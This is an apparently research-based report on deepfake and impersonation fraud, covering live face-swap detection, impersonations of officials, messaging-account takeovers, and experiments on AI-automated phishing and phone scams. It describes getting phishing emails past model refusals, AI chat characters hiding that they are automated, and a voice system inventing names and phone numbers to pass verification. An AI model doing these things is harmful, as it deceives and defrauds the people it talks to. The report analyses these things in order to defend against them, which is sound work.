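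Turning the head seemed to help detection most, and smiling or raising the eyebrows made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made one program harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 91 to 84. That program has a setting that recognises a hand in front of the face and leaves it out of the swap. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the setting off, so they can't be sure the setting was the cause. Still, if an employee asks a caller to pass a hand across the face and the hand looks normal, that is little evidence that the caller is real.

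The complete system missed 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11%. If one caller in 100 were an impostor, only about one in 12 rejected callers would be an impostor. These figures are uncertain because the study had only six volunteers. The study measured detection by software. The evidence that people can judge the gestures by eye comes from the older swaps in *GOTCHA*.

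### Using the light from the screen

*Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (Gerstner and Farid, 2022) describes a test that requires no action from the caller. It uses the light that a screen usually casts on the face of someone on a video call. Software changes what the screen displays, then measures whether the light on the face in the video changes as expected. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) describes a test based on the same principle, in which the screen displays a pattern and the software looks for its reflection in the caller's cornea.

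A prepared video should fail either test because its lighting is already fixed. A live swap is harder to detect because the operator's real face also receives the changing light from the screen. Early programs reproduced that light poorly, but newer ones deliberately copy the operator's lighting onto the false face, which makes it look more natural and may also help it pass the test. The finer reflection in the eye may be harder to copy, but a webcam may fail to capture it. Both papers' results date from 2022, so they can't show how well the tests would work against the programs of 2026.

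### The case for detectors, and the case against relying on them

Detectors can catch fakes that people miss. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, the generator that viewers found hardest to spot turned a still image into a video. Viewers called only 25% of its clips fake, about the same rate as for real videos. Three detectors had AUCs between 80 and 84 on these clips. A caller's seniority also doesn't affect a detector, which can raise an alarm before the employee suspects anything. An alarm during the meeting might have revived the Arup employee's doubts.

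But a detector can only test whether a machine generated the sound or picture. A perfect deepfake detector should have passed both the false Volkov, who wore make-up, and the false Klitschko, who apparently consisted of real interview clips. It should also pass a human mimic, or a real executive whom someone else has deceived. Checking the caller's identity through a separate channel would expose all of these except the deceived executive.

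Before calling, impostors can also buy or download a detector and test their fakes on it, as the contributors to ASVspoof 5 did. The company may use a different detector, but impostors can discard any fake that fails and need only one that works.

The most dangerous misuse of a detector is to treat the absence of an alarm as permission to pay. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a caller is fake. If the detector catches 95% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine calls, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 5%. If it catches only half of the fakes from a new generator, the chance falls only to about 34%. The employee can't tell which figure applies because she doesn't know what program an impostor would be using.

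### Looking for visual flaws

Officials often advise people to look for flaws such as blurred edges around the face, strange blinking or lips that don't match the words. The advice is sound when a flaw is obvious, like the mismatched lips in the Singapore police's footage, but the police were examining a recording they already had reason to suspect.

People mostly don't find such flaws in a good fake. In Shykula and colleagues' study, viewers recognised 52.6% of the new fakes and wrongly called 24% of real videos fake. They could replay each clip up to ten times, but the clips were only five seconds long and had no sound. If an employee starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the caller is fake, these rates mean that noticing something odd should raise the estimate to 69%. Noticing nothing should lower it only to 38%, which is still too high to justify releasing a large payment.

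Live face swaps are no easier to spot. Viewers in the study also saw some older fakes, including swaps made with InSwapper, which is fast enough for live calls, and recognised 20 of 46. Flickering edges can also come from a weak connection or a virtual background, so the advice to look for them also produces false alarms.

Warnings would be more useful if they told employees to hang up and call back if they see a flaw in the picture, and to make the callback even if they don't. An employee who has learned only to look for flaws may feel safer after finding none, and better fakes make this more likely.

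## 2024 to 2026: false ministers, senators and officials

In September 2024 a US senator ended a video call with someone posing as a foreign minister because of the caller's questions, although the face and voice had seemed right. Senior officials are easy to imitate because many of their speeches are public. People also hesitate to question or refuse a minister. Officials are also useful targets because they hold confidential information, know other powerful people and take part in public decisions.

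### The false Kuleba, September 2024

On 19 September 2024, the office of Senator Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email in the name of Dmytro Kuleba asking for a Zoom call (Cluley, 2024, *Deepfake Ukrainian diplomat targeted US senator on Zoom call*). Kuleba had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month, so an approach outside the usual diplomatic channels may have seemed natural.

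The Senate's security office later described the call in a notice to other offices. The call appeared to be live, and the man on screen looked and sounded as Kuleba had in the past. But he asked politically charged questions about the coming presidential election, and the security office thought he was probably trying to get Cardin to comment on a candidate. Punchbowl News' *Foreign Relations chair targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, the first public report of the case, also mentions a question about missiles. The questions made Cardin and his staff suspicious, and they ended the call. The State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba, and the FBI opened an investigation. FOX 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call* names Russia, China and Iran as suspects, but nobody had identified the caller.

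Lawmakers and congressional aides told reporters that the caller posing as Kuleba was "probably" using a deepfake, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). They published no recording or technical analysis. The false Volkov of 2021 managed with make-up because few of his targets knew the real man. Kuleba was much better known, so a look-alike would have had a harder time, and it is reasonable to guess that the caller used some AI. He would not have needed a live face swap, because an impostor who mainly asks questions can record most of them in advance.

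### The Italian defence minister's voice, February 2025

Early in February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or his staff phoned some of the country's richest people. They asked for about €1 million to free Italian journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. Euronews (2025) lists the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Prada's co-founder Patrizio Bertelli and the Beretta family of gun makers among the targets. One accomplice pretended to be a general, according to LaPresse (2025).

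The gang behind the silicone mask of Jean-Yves Le Drian had used almost the same story ten years earlier.

Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. The callers allegedly then asked him for another million. Crosetto described the fraud on X, and several of the targets filed criminal complaints. Moratti was the only one of the first four complainants who had paid, according to ANSA's *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025), although prosecutors thought there might be other victims.

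Officials at first expected the money to be hard to recover, but within about a week Milan prosecutors had found it in a Dutch bank account and had it frozen. Reuters later confirmed its recovery. By 14 February the prosecutors were investigating two Dutch nationals, one of whom had a record of serious offences, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025).

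The Italian press consistently described the voice as artificial, and Crosetto wrote of "my falsified voice", but these descriptions reflect only the impressions of the people involved. Because there were so many targets, investigators had a better chance than usual of finding someone who had recorded a call, but the case became known as an AI fraud before any laboratory result was public.

### Susie Wiles's contacts, May 2025

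In May 2025 senators, governors and business leaders received text messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Donald Trump's chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by SecurityWeek. Trump told reporters that "they breached the phone", but it remains unclear how the impostor got the contacts.

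Some recipients at first believed that the requests were official. The impostor asked one lawmaker to list people whom the president could pardon. According to Townhall, others became suspicious because the messages came from a number that wasn't Wiles's and the impostor asked questions about Trump that she should have been able to answer. The impostor also raised suspicion by trying to move the conversation to another messaging app, such as Telegram, and in one case by requesting a cash transfer.

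Some of the people called heard a voice that sounded like Wiles. Officials suspected AI but did not confirm it, according to The Daily Beast. The contact list probably helped the impostor more than the voice did, because it showed who knew Wiles well enough to take her call and supplied their private numbers.

The White House and the FBI investigated. FBI agents also briefed congressional staff on protecting their phones, and a senator complained that the agents had not recommended stronger protections already built into most phones, according to Krebs on Security's *Senator Chides FBI for Weak Advice on Mobile Security* (2025).

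### The false Rubio, June 2025

In mid-June someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers, a US senator and a state governor through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and texted one an invitation to talk on Signal, according to The Star's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

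The State Department warned all US embassies and consulates about the attempts in a cable on 3 July. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The department did not explain how anyone had recognised them as false, and the only request it described was the invitation to Signal. The impostor may have wanted information, access to accounts or money.

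According to the cable, the voice was artificially generated. This claim deserves more weight than the one about Wiles, because a voicemail leaves a recording that specialists can examine, as Nisos did in 2020 with the false chief executive's message. The department did not publish the recordings or say whether anyone had analysed them.

### The pattern in the FBI's warnings

In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Its longer December notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traces such activity back to 2023 and includes members of Congress and cabinet-level officials among those impersonated.

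The approach usually begins with a text message about a subject the target knows well. Almost immediately, the impostor suggests moving to Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram, where the conversation continues, perhaps about trade negotiations or relations between two countries. Before asking for anything, the impostor may offer a meeting with the president or mention that a company is considering the target for its board.

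The impostor may ask for a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank, an introduction to someone the target knows, or a code that gives access to the target's contact list. The earlier flattery makes some of these requests plausible. Someone who expects a seat on a company's board would not be surprised to be asked for identity documents, and the impostor can present the request as vetting, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials dates back to 2023*.

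Moving to another app helps the impostor because the new account can carry the official's name and photograph, and the target no longer expects a familiar phone number. The link that supposedly opens the new conversation can instead lead to a page that steals login details. The suggestion to switch apps also seems normal because senior members of the Trump administration regularly used Signal for government business.

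The notices do not name the impersonated officials or give the number of victims. The FBI also does not say whether one group or many were responsible, so the Wiles and Rubio impostors may be unconnected.

The FBI advises people to look out for unnatural movements or a delay in the voice, but listening tests and video studies have shown why these signs are unreliable. Its more useful advice is to treat a new number or app as unverified, even when the name is familiar, and to confirm it through a channel already known to be genuine. In the Rubio case, a foreign minister's office could have checked with the US embassy.

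### How one account leads to the next

Impostors can use a stolen contact list to choose whom to approach and whom to imitate. They then send another round of messages, posing as either the last victim or another prominent person the new target might expect to hear from, according to a footnote in the FBI's December notice quoted by CyberScoop.

An impostor gains even more by taking over the victim's account. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes two ways of doing this. The first exploits the fact that messaging apps let people use one account on several devices. The attacker poses as a contact and sends a link or QR code, and when the victim follows it, the attacker's device is added to the account. Both of them can then use the account, and the victim may not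 realise that anything has changed.

In the second method, the attacker pretends to be the app's support service, asks for the victim's PIN and verification code, and uses them to take over the account. The victim then loses access. Neither method breaks the app's encryption. The app delivers readable messages to the attacker because it treats the attacker's device as the victim's.

The impostor now writes from the real owner's account, often in the middle of an existing conversation. Asking in the same chat whether the message is genuine doesn't help, because the impostor can answer. A personal question is also a weaker check if the impostor has read the old messages. The recipient has to leave the app and phone the account's owner on a known number or speak to them in person.

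Whether such a campaign spreads by itself depends on how many people each account can reach and how many of them it deceives:

newly captured accounts per captured account = n × q

Here n is the number of contacts who receive a message and q is the share who hand over access. With 500 contacts and a 1% success rate, each account leads to five more, and those five lead to 25. At 0.1%, each account leads to only half an account on average, and the chain dies out unless the attackers keep finding new targets themselves. In practice, contact lists overlap and people warn each other, so growth slows. But the calculation shows why a message that rarely works can still be worth sending from an account with a large address book.

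In October 2026 unknown attackers broke into the email account of a local manager of Germany's governing party, the CDU, in Heilbronn. They used it to send fraudulent messages to 6,500 people, including Chancellor Friedrich Merz, according to ntv's *Hacker kapern CDU-Konto und schicken Phishing-Mail an Merz* (2026). Deceiving just one recipient could give the attackers a replacement for the captured account.

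### Captured Signal accounts in 2026

The attackers in the largest documented campaign of this kind mainly tricked people by posing as a messaging app's support staff. By March 2026, attackers linked to Russian intelligence had gained access to thousands of messaging accounts worldwide, according to the FBI and CISA. Their targets included current and former officials, soldiers, politicians and journalists. The agencies' June update, *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), attributes the campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and to others working for the Russian military services. Moscow has repeatedly denied spying on other countries.

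In Germany, the attackers reportedly took over about 300 accounts belonging to people in politics (The Star, *Germany suspects Russia is behind Signal phishing that targeted top officials*, 2026). They also targeted two government ministers. Julia Klöckner, president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, reportedly lost control of her account (heise online, *Signal phishing warning*). Attackers had written to almost 14,000 accounts as early as January, and Signal responded by adding stronger warnings to its app (Reuter, *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*, 2026).

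The false support service went by the name "Signal Security Support ChatBot", but neither the American agencies nor the German press reported that it used AI. The deception required only a few prepared sentences about suspicious activity on the account.

By June the attackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, which open stored copies of a user's messages. A stolen key stays valid even if the victim creates a new account with the same phone number, so the attacker may be able to take over that account too. The victim can generate a new key, but the attacker still has any backup they have already downloaded.

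More messages in the names of friends and colleagues followed in the autumn. In October the French lawyer Guillaume Champeau received a Signal message that seemed to come from a good friend with whom he often discussed politics. It invited him to a Telegram group about events affecting critical infrastructure. In November about half a dozen journalists received messages in the name of a German colleague, with a story about the negotiations over Ukraine and a link that appeared to lead to a video meeting. Anyone who followed the steps would have added the attackers' device to their Telegram account, according to Hock (2026) in *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger*. The French targets included a member of the National Assembly.

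Analysts found that the French and German messages used the same servers and the same custom program, and some evidence pointed to one of the Russian groups named by the FBI. It is unclear whether the new messages deceived anyone. They contained no cloned voice, and the attackers relied on a well-chosen sender and subject, as the impostors in the FBI's notices do at first.

### Singapore's false prime minister, May 2026

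The strongest public evidence of AI in these cases comes from the Singapore fraud in which police later obtained a recording of the meeting. The victim received a WhatsApp message with the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the secretary to the cabinet, and an email from an address containing that name. The email asked for urgent financial help with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. An apparently official letter with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's signature promised that the government would repay the money within 15 business days.

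The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom conference that seemed to include the prime minister, the president, Canada's foreign minister and other dignitaries. Someone posing as a lawyer then contacted him, and he sent at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million) to a company's account. He later became suspicious and on 14 May asked the real secretary to the cabinet, who exposed the fraud. If he had asked before the first transfer, he would not have lost the money. These details come from the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

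Besides the mismatched lips, the Singapore Police Force noticed a distorted background and a partly hidden Zoom logo that did not line up with the people in front of it. The police concluded that the fraudsters had edited parts of the video with AI. The false prime minister's closing remarks acknowledged the victim's attendance. This does not prove that the meeting was live, because the fraudsters could have prepared the remarks if they knew in advance who was coming.

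The fraudsters seemed to choose business people who had dealt with officials before. Such people are more likely to believe that a minister would contact them, and may already have a message from the real official to compare with the false one. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes the case as part of criminals' wider use of leaders' faces in the region.

Singapore's police tell the public that government officials will never ask for a money transfer by email, phone or video call. Anyone who follows this advice can refuse such a request without having to judge whether the prime minister on a video call is real.

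### What the impostors wanted

Like the Crosetto and Singapore fraudsters, most criminals who impersonate officials to the general public want money, and they often threaten people with arrest to get it. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. It does not give the number that involved AI, though some clearly did. SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026) reports that fraudsters have used AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials to send crime victims to false complaint websites, where they collect details for further fraud. Markovic's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026) reports that others cloned candidates' voices before the US midterm elections of November 2026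 to obtain money and voters' data.

The Signal attackers wanted access to accounts, both for the information in them and to reach other people. Outsiders would find the two aims hard to separate, since anyone who takes over a politician's account gets both the messages and the contacts.

The caller who reached Cardin most likely wanted to cause embarrassment. Cardin headed the foreign relations committee, and a recording of him commenting on a presidential candidate, apparently to a Ukrainian politician, would have been awkward for both countries a few weeks before an election. The Russian duo behind the false Volkov had made a career of such recordings. But the caller may also have wanted to learn Cardin's position or influence the election, and the caller's questions would have suited any of these aims.

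The Wiles impersonation is the hardest to classify. The request for a list of possible pardons suggests an interest in information or influence, while the request for cash suggests ordinary fraud. One person may have made both requests, or several people may have used the same stolen contacts.

### Votes and official acts

None of these cases is known to have changed a vote or another official act. Cardin ended the call, and the approaches in Rubio's name failed. The lawmaker who was asked for a pardon list came closer to acting on a false instruction, but no evidence has emerged that a list reached the president or affected a pardon. The nearest example is still the press release that Vienna's mayor issued in 2022 about a conversation with the false Klitschko. It announced a meeting that had not taken place, but it contained no official decision.

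Influence on a legislator could easily go unnoticed. A senator might change a vote because someone impersonating a trusted foreign minister said that an ally opposed a weapons shipment, and never learn that the call was fake. Even if an investigator discovered the call, it would be hard to show that it decided the vote, because the senator would also have heard from colleagues, staff and constituents. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that no one has carried out a forged instruction than that no one has been subtly influenced.

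Such successes are also likely to be rare. A parliament usually votes after days or weeks of discussion, during which a false claim about an ally's position is likely to reach someone who can check it. Changing one vote also matters only when the result is very close. An impostor is more likely to succeed by requesting something one official can do quickly and privately, such as sharing a confidential document or recommending someone for a pardon. As with an employee who can release a payment alone, an independent check by a second person would help.

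## 2024 to 2026: AI that runs the whole conversation

A criminal who phones with a cloned voice still has to hold the conversation, so a gang can make only as many calls at once as it has callers. Since 2024, researchers have removed that limit in experiments by having software look up the target, write the messages and talk on the phone. By 2026 criminals were using software to hold written conversations with tens of thousands of people. Most public evidence on fully automated phone calls still comes from laboratories.

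### How the parts fit together

To approach targets in writing, the operator gives the software an aim and a list of names or email addresses. The software searches the web for each person. A language model condenses the results into a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues, then writes a message tailored to that profile.

An AI-run phone call requires three programs working in a loop. Speech recognition turns the target's words into text. A language model reads that text, the conversation so far and a description of the character it should play, then writes a reply. Speech synthesis speaks the reply in a stock voice or a clone of a particular person's voice, and the system listens again.

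Timing is the hardest part. The system has to reply before the silence sounds odd, without interrupting someone who has only paused to look for a document or spell out a name.

### Tailored emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested the written part on 101 people, mostly from universities. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email and counted who clicked the link:

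| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with corrections by a person | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so the table compares 3 clicks with 13 or 14. That is enough to show that the tailored emails drew more clicks than spam, but not that AI is as good as an expert. In a group this small, a 54% click rate is consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 70%. The experts also wrote a single invitation for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message.

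The participants were unusually easy to reach because they had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. But 41 of them showed no sign of activity in the following week, so some may never have seen the message.

In the same study, the AI's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and 71% of its emails needed no human changes. Three-quarters of AI emails from 2023 had needed changes to be credible or relevant. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI used four cents' worth of computing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report the same click rates in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

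In a much larger test, by contrast, a human expert outperformed AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Their software produced each tailored message from just an email address, for three cents. About 10.0% of recipients clicked on these messages, compared with 3.7% and 4.1% for two generic ones. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets got 24.2% to click.

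These figures probably overstate the advantage over generic messages. Everyone who received a tailored email had public information online, but most people who received a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to some staff with public information, and about 5% to 7% of them clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring raised the click rate to about 1.5 to 2 times as high, rather than nearly three times.

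Tailoring helped least with the people who had the most written about them online. Of these people, 6.3% clicked on tailored emails, compared with 5.3% and 5.6% for generic ones. The model paraphrased more and used fewer specific details when it had more material to work from. The generic groups were small here, but the result suggests that well-known people are not necessarily easier targets for such software.

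The university had warned its staff to expect test emails, which probably lowered all the rates. The researchers also used small models on their own computer, and a commercial model wrote better profiles in an informal trial. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. The 54% from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a criminal could expect.

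None of these tests measured actual theft. Researchers cannot ethically try to rob people who have not agreed to take part, and people who have agreed may behave differently. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoids this problem by asking people how suspicious an email looks, but their answers show even less about what they would do at work.

### Automated phone calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system that connected commercial speech and language programs in the loop above. The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls from the system, one of them fraudulent. In that call, the system tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious.

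Overall, 52% of participants gave away the information. The share was 77% among the 60 who had received no warning and 33% among the 60 who had heard that the company had already suffered phone fraud and that its staff had to protect its information.

These percentages are weak evidence of how real secretaries would behave. The participants had no job to lose and no real secret to protect, and the unwarned group knew only that they should behave professionally. The effect of the warnings is more informative, because all four groups played the same role. The simple rule of referring callers elsewhere also helped. Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 sent the caller to a colleague or the company's general email address, and the system hung up.

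The calls did not sound fully human. In a quarter of them, the average delay before a reply was more than 2.1 seconds. The system also cut people off while they were spelling out passwords. When the researchers revealed that the callers were machines, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Some of that may be hindsight. Since 52% of participants disclosed the information, at least a third must have both disclosed it and said they had noticed.

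People can evidently recognise that a caller is a machine without recognising a fraud, since honest companies use automated callers too. A system that imitates an employee's boss can't rely on being taken for a legitimate automated caller, because the employee expects a human. ViKing used stock voices and posed as strangers, so the experiment did not test whether software could sustain a conversation as someone the target knows.

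*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether software could complete a scam once the victim had been persuaded. The software talked to a researcher playing a gullible victim while it operated websites, for example to log in to an account and make a transfer. It attempted five kinds of scam five times each and succeeded in 36% of the runs, with rates from 20% to 60% depending on the scam. Many runs failed because the software misheard words, such as a password.

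Successful runs cost under $0.75 on average, not counting failed attempts. The bank transfer worked once in five attempts and cost $2.51 when it did. If the failed attempts cost as much, each success cost about $12.55 in total, which is still trivial compared with what a thief might take.

Neither experiment measured how often software could complete a whole fraud, because the ViKing experiment tested only persuasion and Fang and colleagues tested only the actions that follow. Both date from 2024. Speech programs have since become faster and language models much more capable, so the delays and mishearings are probably less of an obstacle in 2026.

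### What one attempt is worth

A criminal deciding whether to automate can compare

expected return per attempt = success rate × sum taken − cost

Heiding and colleagues made such an estimate for ordinary phishing. They assumed that a successful theft brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. Because they lacked data on fraud, they took that percentage from typical rates for online marketing. An automated email therefore brings in an average of 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72. After subtracting 14 cents for computing, sending and a minute of labour at the average Russian wage, $1.58 remains. An email written by an expert brings in about the same but takes half an hour of labour, so it loses about $1.01.

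The researchers put the cost of building the tool at $16,120, which a criminal would recover after about 10,200 emails. If only 10% of recipients click, as at the German university, the return per email falls to 18 cents and the criminal needs to send about 90,000. Coding agents could do much of the building in 2026, which would reduce the number of emails needed.

Business payments are larger, so the trade-off between using a person and using a program changes. Suppose an automated attempt to deceive an approver costs €1 and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, while a human attempt costs €40 and succeeds 2.4 times as often. The 2.4 ratio comes from the clicks at the German university, and the other numbers are invented.

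| | Automated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| Cost per attempt | €1 | €40 |
| Expected return on a €20,000 payment | €19 | €8 |
| Expected return on a €5 million payment | €4,999 | €11,960 |

When the target is a clerk who can release €20,000, the program earns more per attempt than a person does and can make far more attempts. Its expected return from approaching 5,000 such clerks is €95,000. A person who manages 40 approaches a week can expect €320 a week.

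For an executive who can release €5 million, the human's higher success rate is worth €7,000 per attempt, while automation saves only €39. The two methods break even at a payment of about €28,000. Each extra percentage point of success on a €5 million payment is worth €50,000, so a gang would do better to spend weeks studying one executive. It could still use AI for research, translation or the voice, but it has little reason to save money on the person directing the fraud.

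Criminals seem to divide their work in a similar way. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of scams that begin as romances, said that senior specialists take over to extract large sums. According to the study, specialists will probably keep this role even as software does more of the earlier conversation.

The calculation for the 5,000 clerks also overestimates the criminal's chances because it treats the attempts as independent. Clerks report suspicious calls, companies warn each other, and banks block accounts that receive stolen money. Each successful payment also needs a mule account, which a language model can't supply. If a company requires callbacks for every change of bank details, later automated calls to that company are no more likely to succeed than the first.

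### Criminal use by 2026

In 2025, offenders mostly added AI to what they were already doing, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a partly automated operation in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. An automated chatbot handled some of the conversation, and people typed requests into ChatGPT for the rest.

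Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of scale. A Chinese app studio used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Users paid for coins to keep chatting.

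About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to make live video calls and follow users on social media. These workers convinced users that the app was authentic. Even these workers mostly chose between replies that another AI model had suggested.

Unlike the participants in the experiments, these users had not agreed to be deceived, so the case is much stronger evidence that automated deception works at scale. But they were looking for conversation and paying small amounts for it. An accounts clerk has less reason to keep talking to a stranger and more reason to check a request.

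The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose targets were closer to those of business fraud. The group used AI to research and register web domains, send phishing emails and watch for successes, while a human mainly adjusted the instructions. Its targets included more than 20 organisations, including ministries and defence companies, and it took mail from at least eight. The group also had custom malware and other ways in, so it is unclear from the report how many of these break-ins depended on automated messages.

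Many scam operations still use human workers. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* described a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. The network used it to invent characters and translate conversations, according to Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*. OpenAI also found signs of human trafficking and forced labour. Gangs that can force people to work for almost nothing have less reason to replace them with AI.

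Nobody knows what share of fraud AI now conducts. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* cites 2025 data from the telecoms company Verizon showing that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled in two years. Such counts depend on detecting AI text, and detection is unreliable. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), the researchers could not tell which scam messages a machine had written.

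The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by outside experts, found that criminals increasingly use AI for scams but that there was little evidence of AI content manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The dating apps now provide substantial evidence of such manipulation, though for small payments in text chats and not for company transfers by phone.

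### Lies that nobody scripted

An automated impostor may make false claims that its operator did not write. When a participant in the ViKing experiment asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the system made one up, along with a history of meetings, and the participant ended the call. In other calls it invented a surname, an email address and a direct phone number when people wanted to verify its identity.

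The researchers had told the system to play a false character, and it invented only the supporting details. In the dating apps, the operator had explicitly told the AI characters never to admit that they were automated. Neither case shows an AI system deciding on its own to hide its identity.

For an employee, the invented phone number matters more than whether the AI acted on its own initiative, because it shows that an automated caller can respond to a request for verification as readily as a human fraudster.

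### Refusals, bans and filters

AI developers train their models to refuse requests that would help someone commit fraud. But a phishing email that proposes a research project can have the same wording as a genuine one and differ only in the sender's intention. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for a phishing email, but the researchers still obtained the emails they needed. A year later, Heiding and Lermen found that six leading models differed widely in how well they resisted misuse.

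Claude had even less evidence of misuse in the dating apps, where its instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot. No single conversation revealed the false advertising or the payments. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in character.

A developer can also look for patterns across accounts and ban the operators. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and shared its findings with other developers, whose models the studio had also used. Bans may not last, because such operators buy access through resellers and rotate accounts. In an unrelated case in the same report, a banned operator returned within days.

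Refusals and bans do not stop a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer. Czybik and colleagues used this setup in their research, partly because a real attacker might want to avoid a company that could monitor their requests. Their models were weaker than the commercial ones of the time, so safeguards on commercial models can still leave criminals with worse results.

OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That ratio is a poor measure of the balance of harm, because a criminal can send a script from one conversation to thousands of people.

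Language models can also screen incoming mail. In Heiding and colleagues' test, one model flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would be far too high for a busy accounts department. When the researchers tested the German university's commercial filter on 3,949 of their phishing emails, it flagged only one.

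## 2025 and 2026: deceiving people who control critical systems

Some employees never release payments but control the accounts, software or equipment that other people depend on. Impostors usually ask them to do something more routine than transfer €400,000, such as issue a new password or install an update. The employees may not realise they are approving anything.

### Help desks and lost passwords

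Employees often call a help desk because they have forgotten a password or lost a phone and can't prove who they are in the usual way. An agent sets a new password during the call and may also reset multifactor authentication, which requires further proof besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. A caller who impersonates an employee and gets both resets can log in as that employee.

Intruders reportedly used this method in September 2023 against MGM Resorts, an American casino company, which put the cost at about $100 million. In July 2025 Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told members of parliament that an attack on the company that spring had also begun with an impersonation.

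In July 2025 Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the technology company that had run its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. The suit includes three partial transcripts of recorded calls to the help desk, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). In them, the intruder asks for new passwords and the agents comply without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. In one call the intruder complains of being unable to connect without a password, and the agent offers to provide one.

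The agents were supposed to check callers through Clorox's identity system and notify the relevant staff after every reset, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel. Clorox alleges that the intruder got past the agents twice in one day and that the agents also reset multifactor authentication. It is claiming $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage, CPO Magazine reports.

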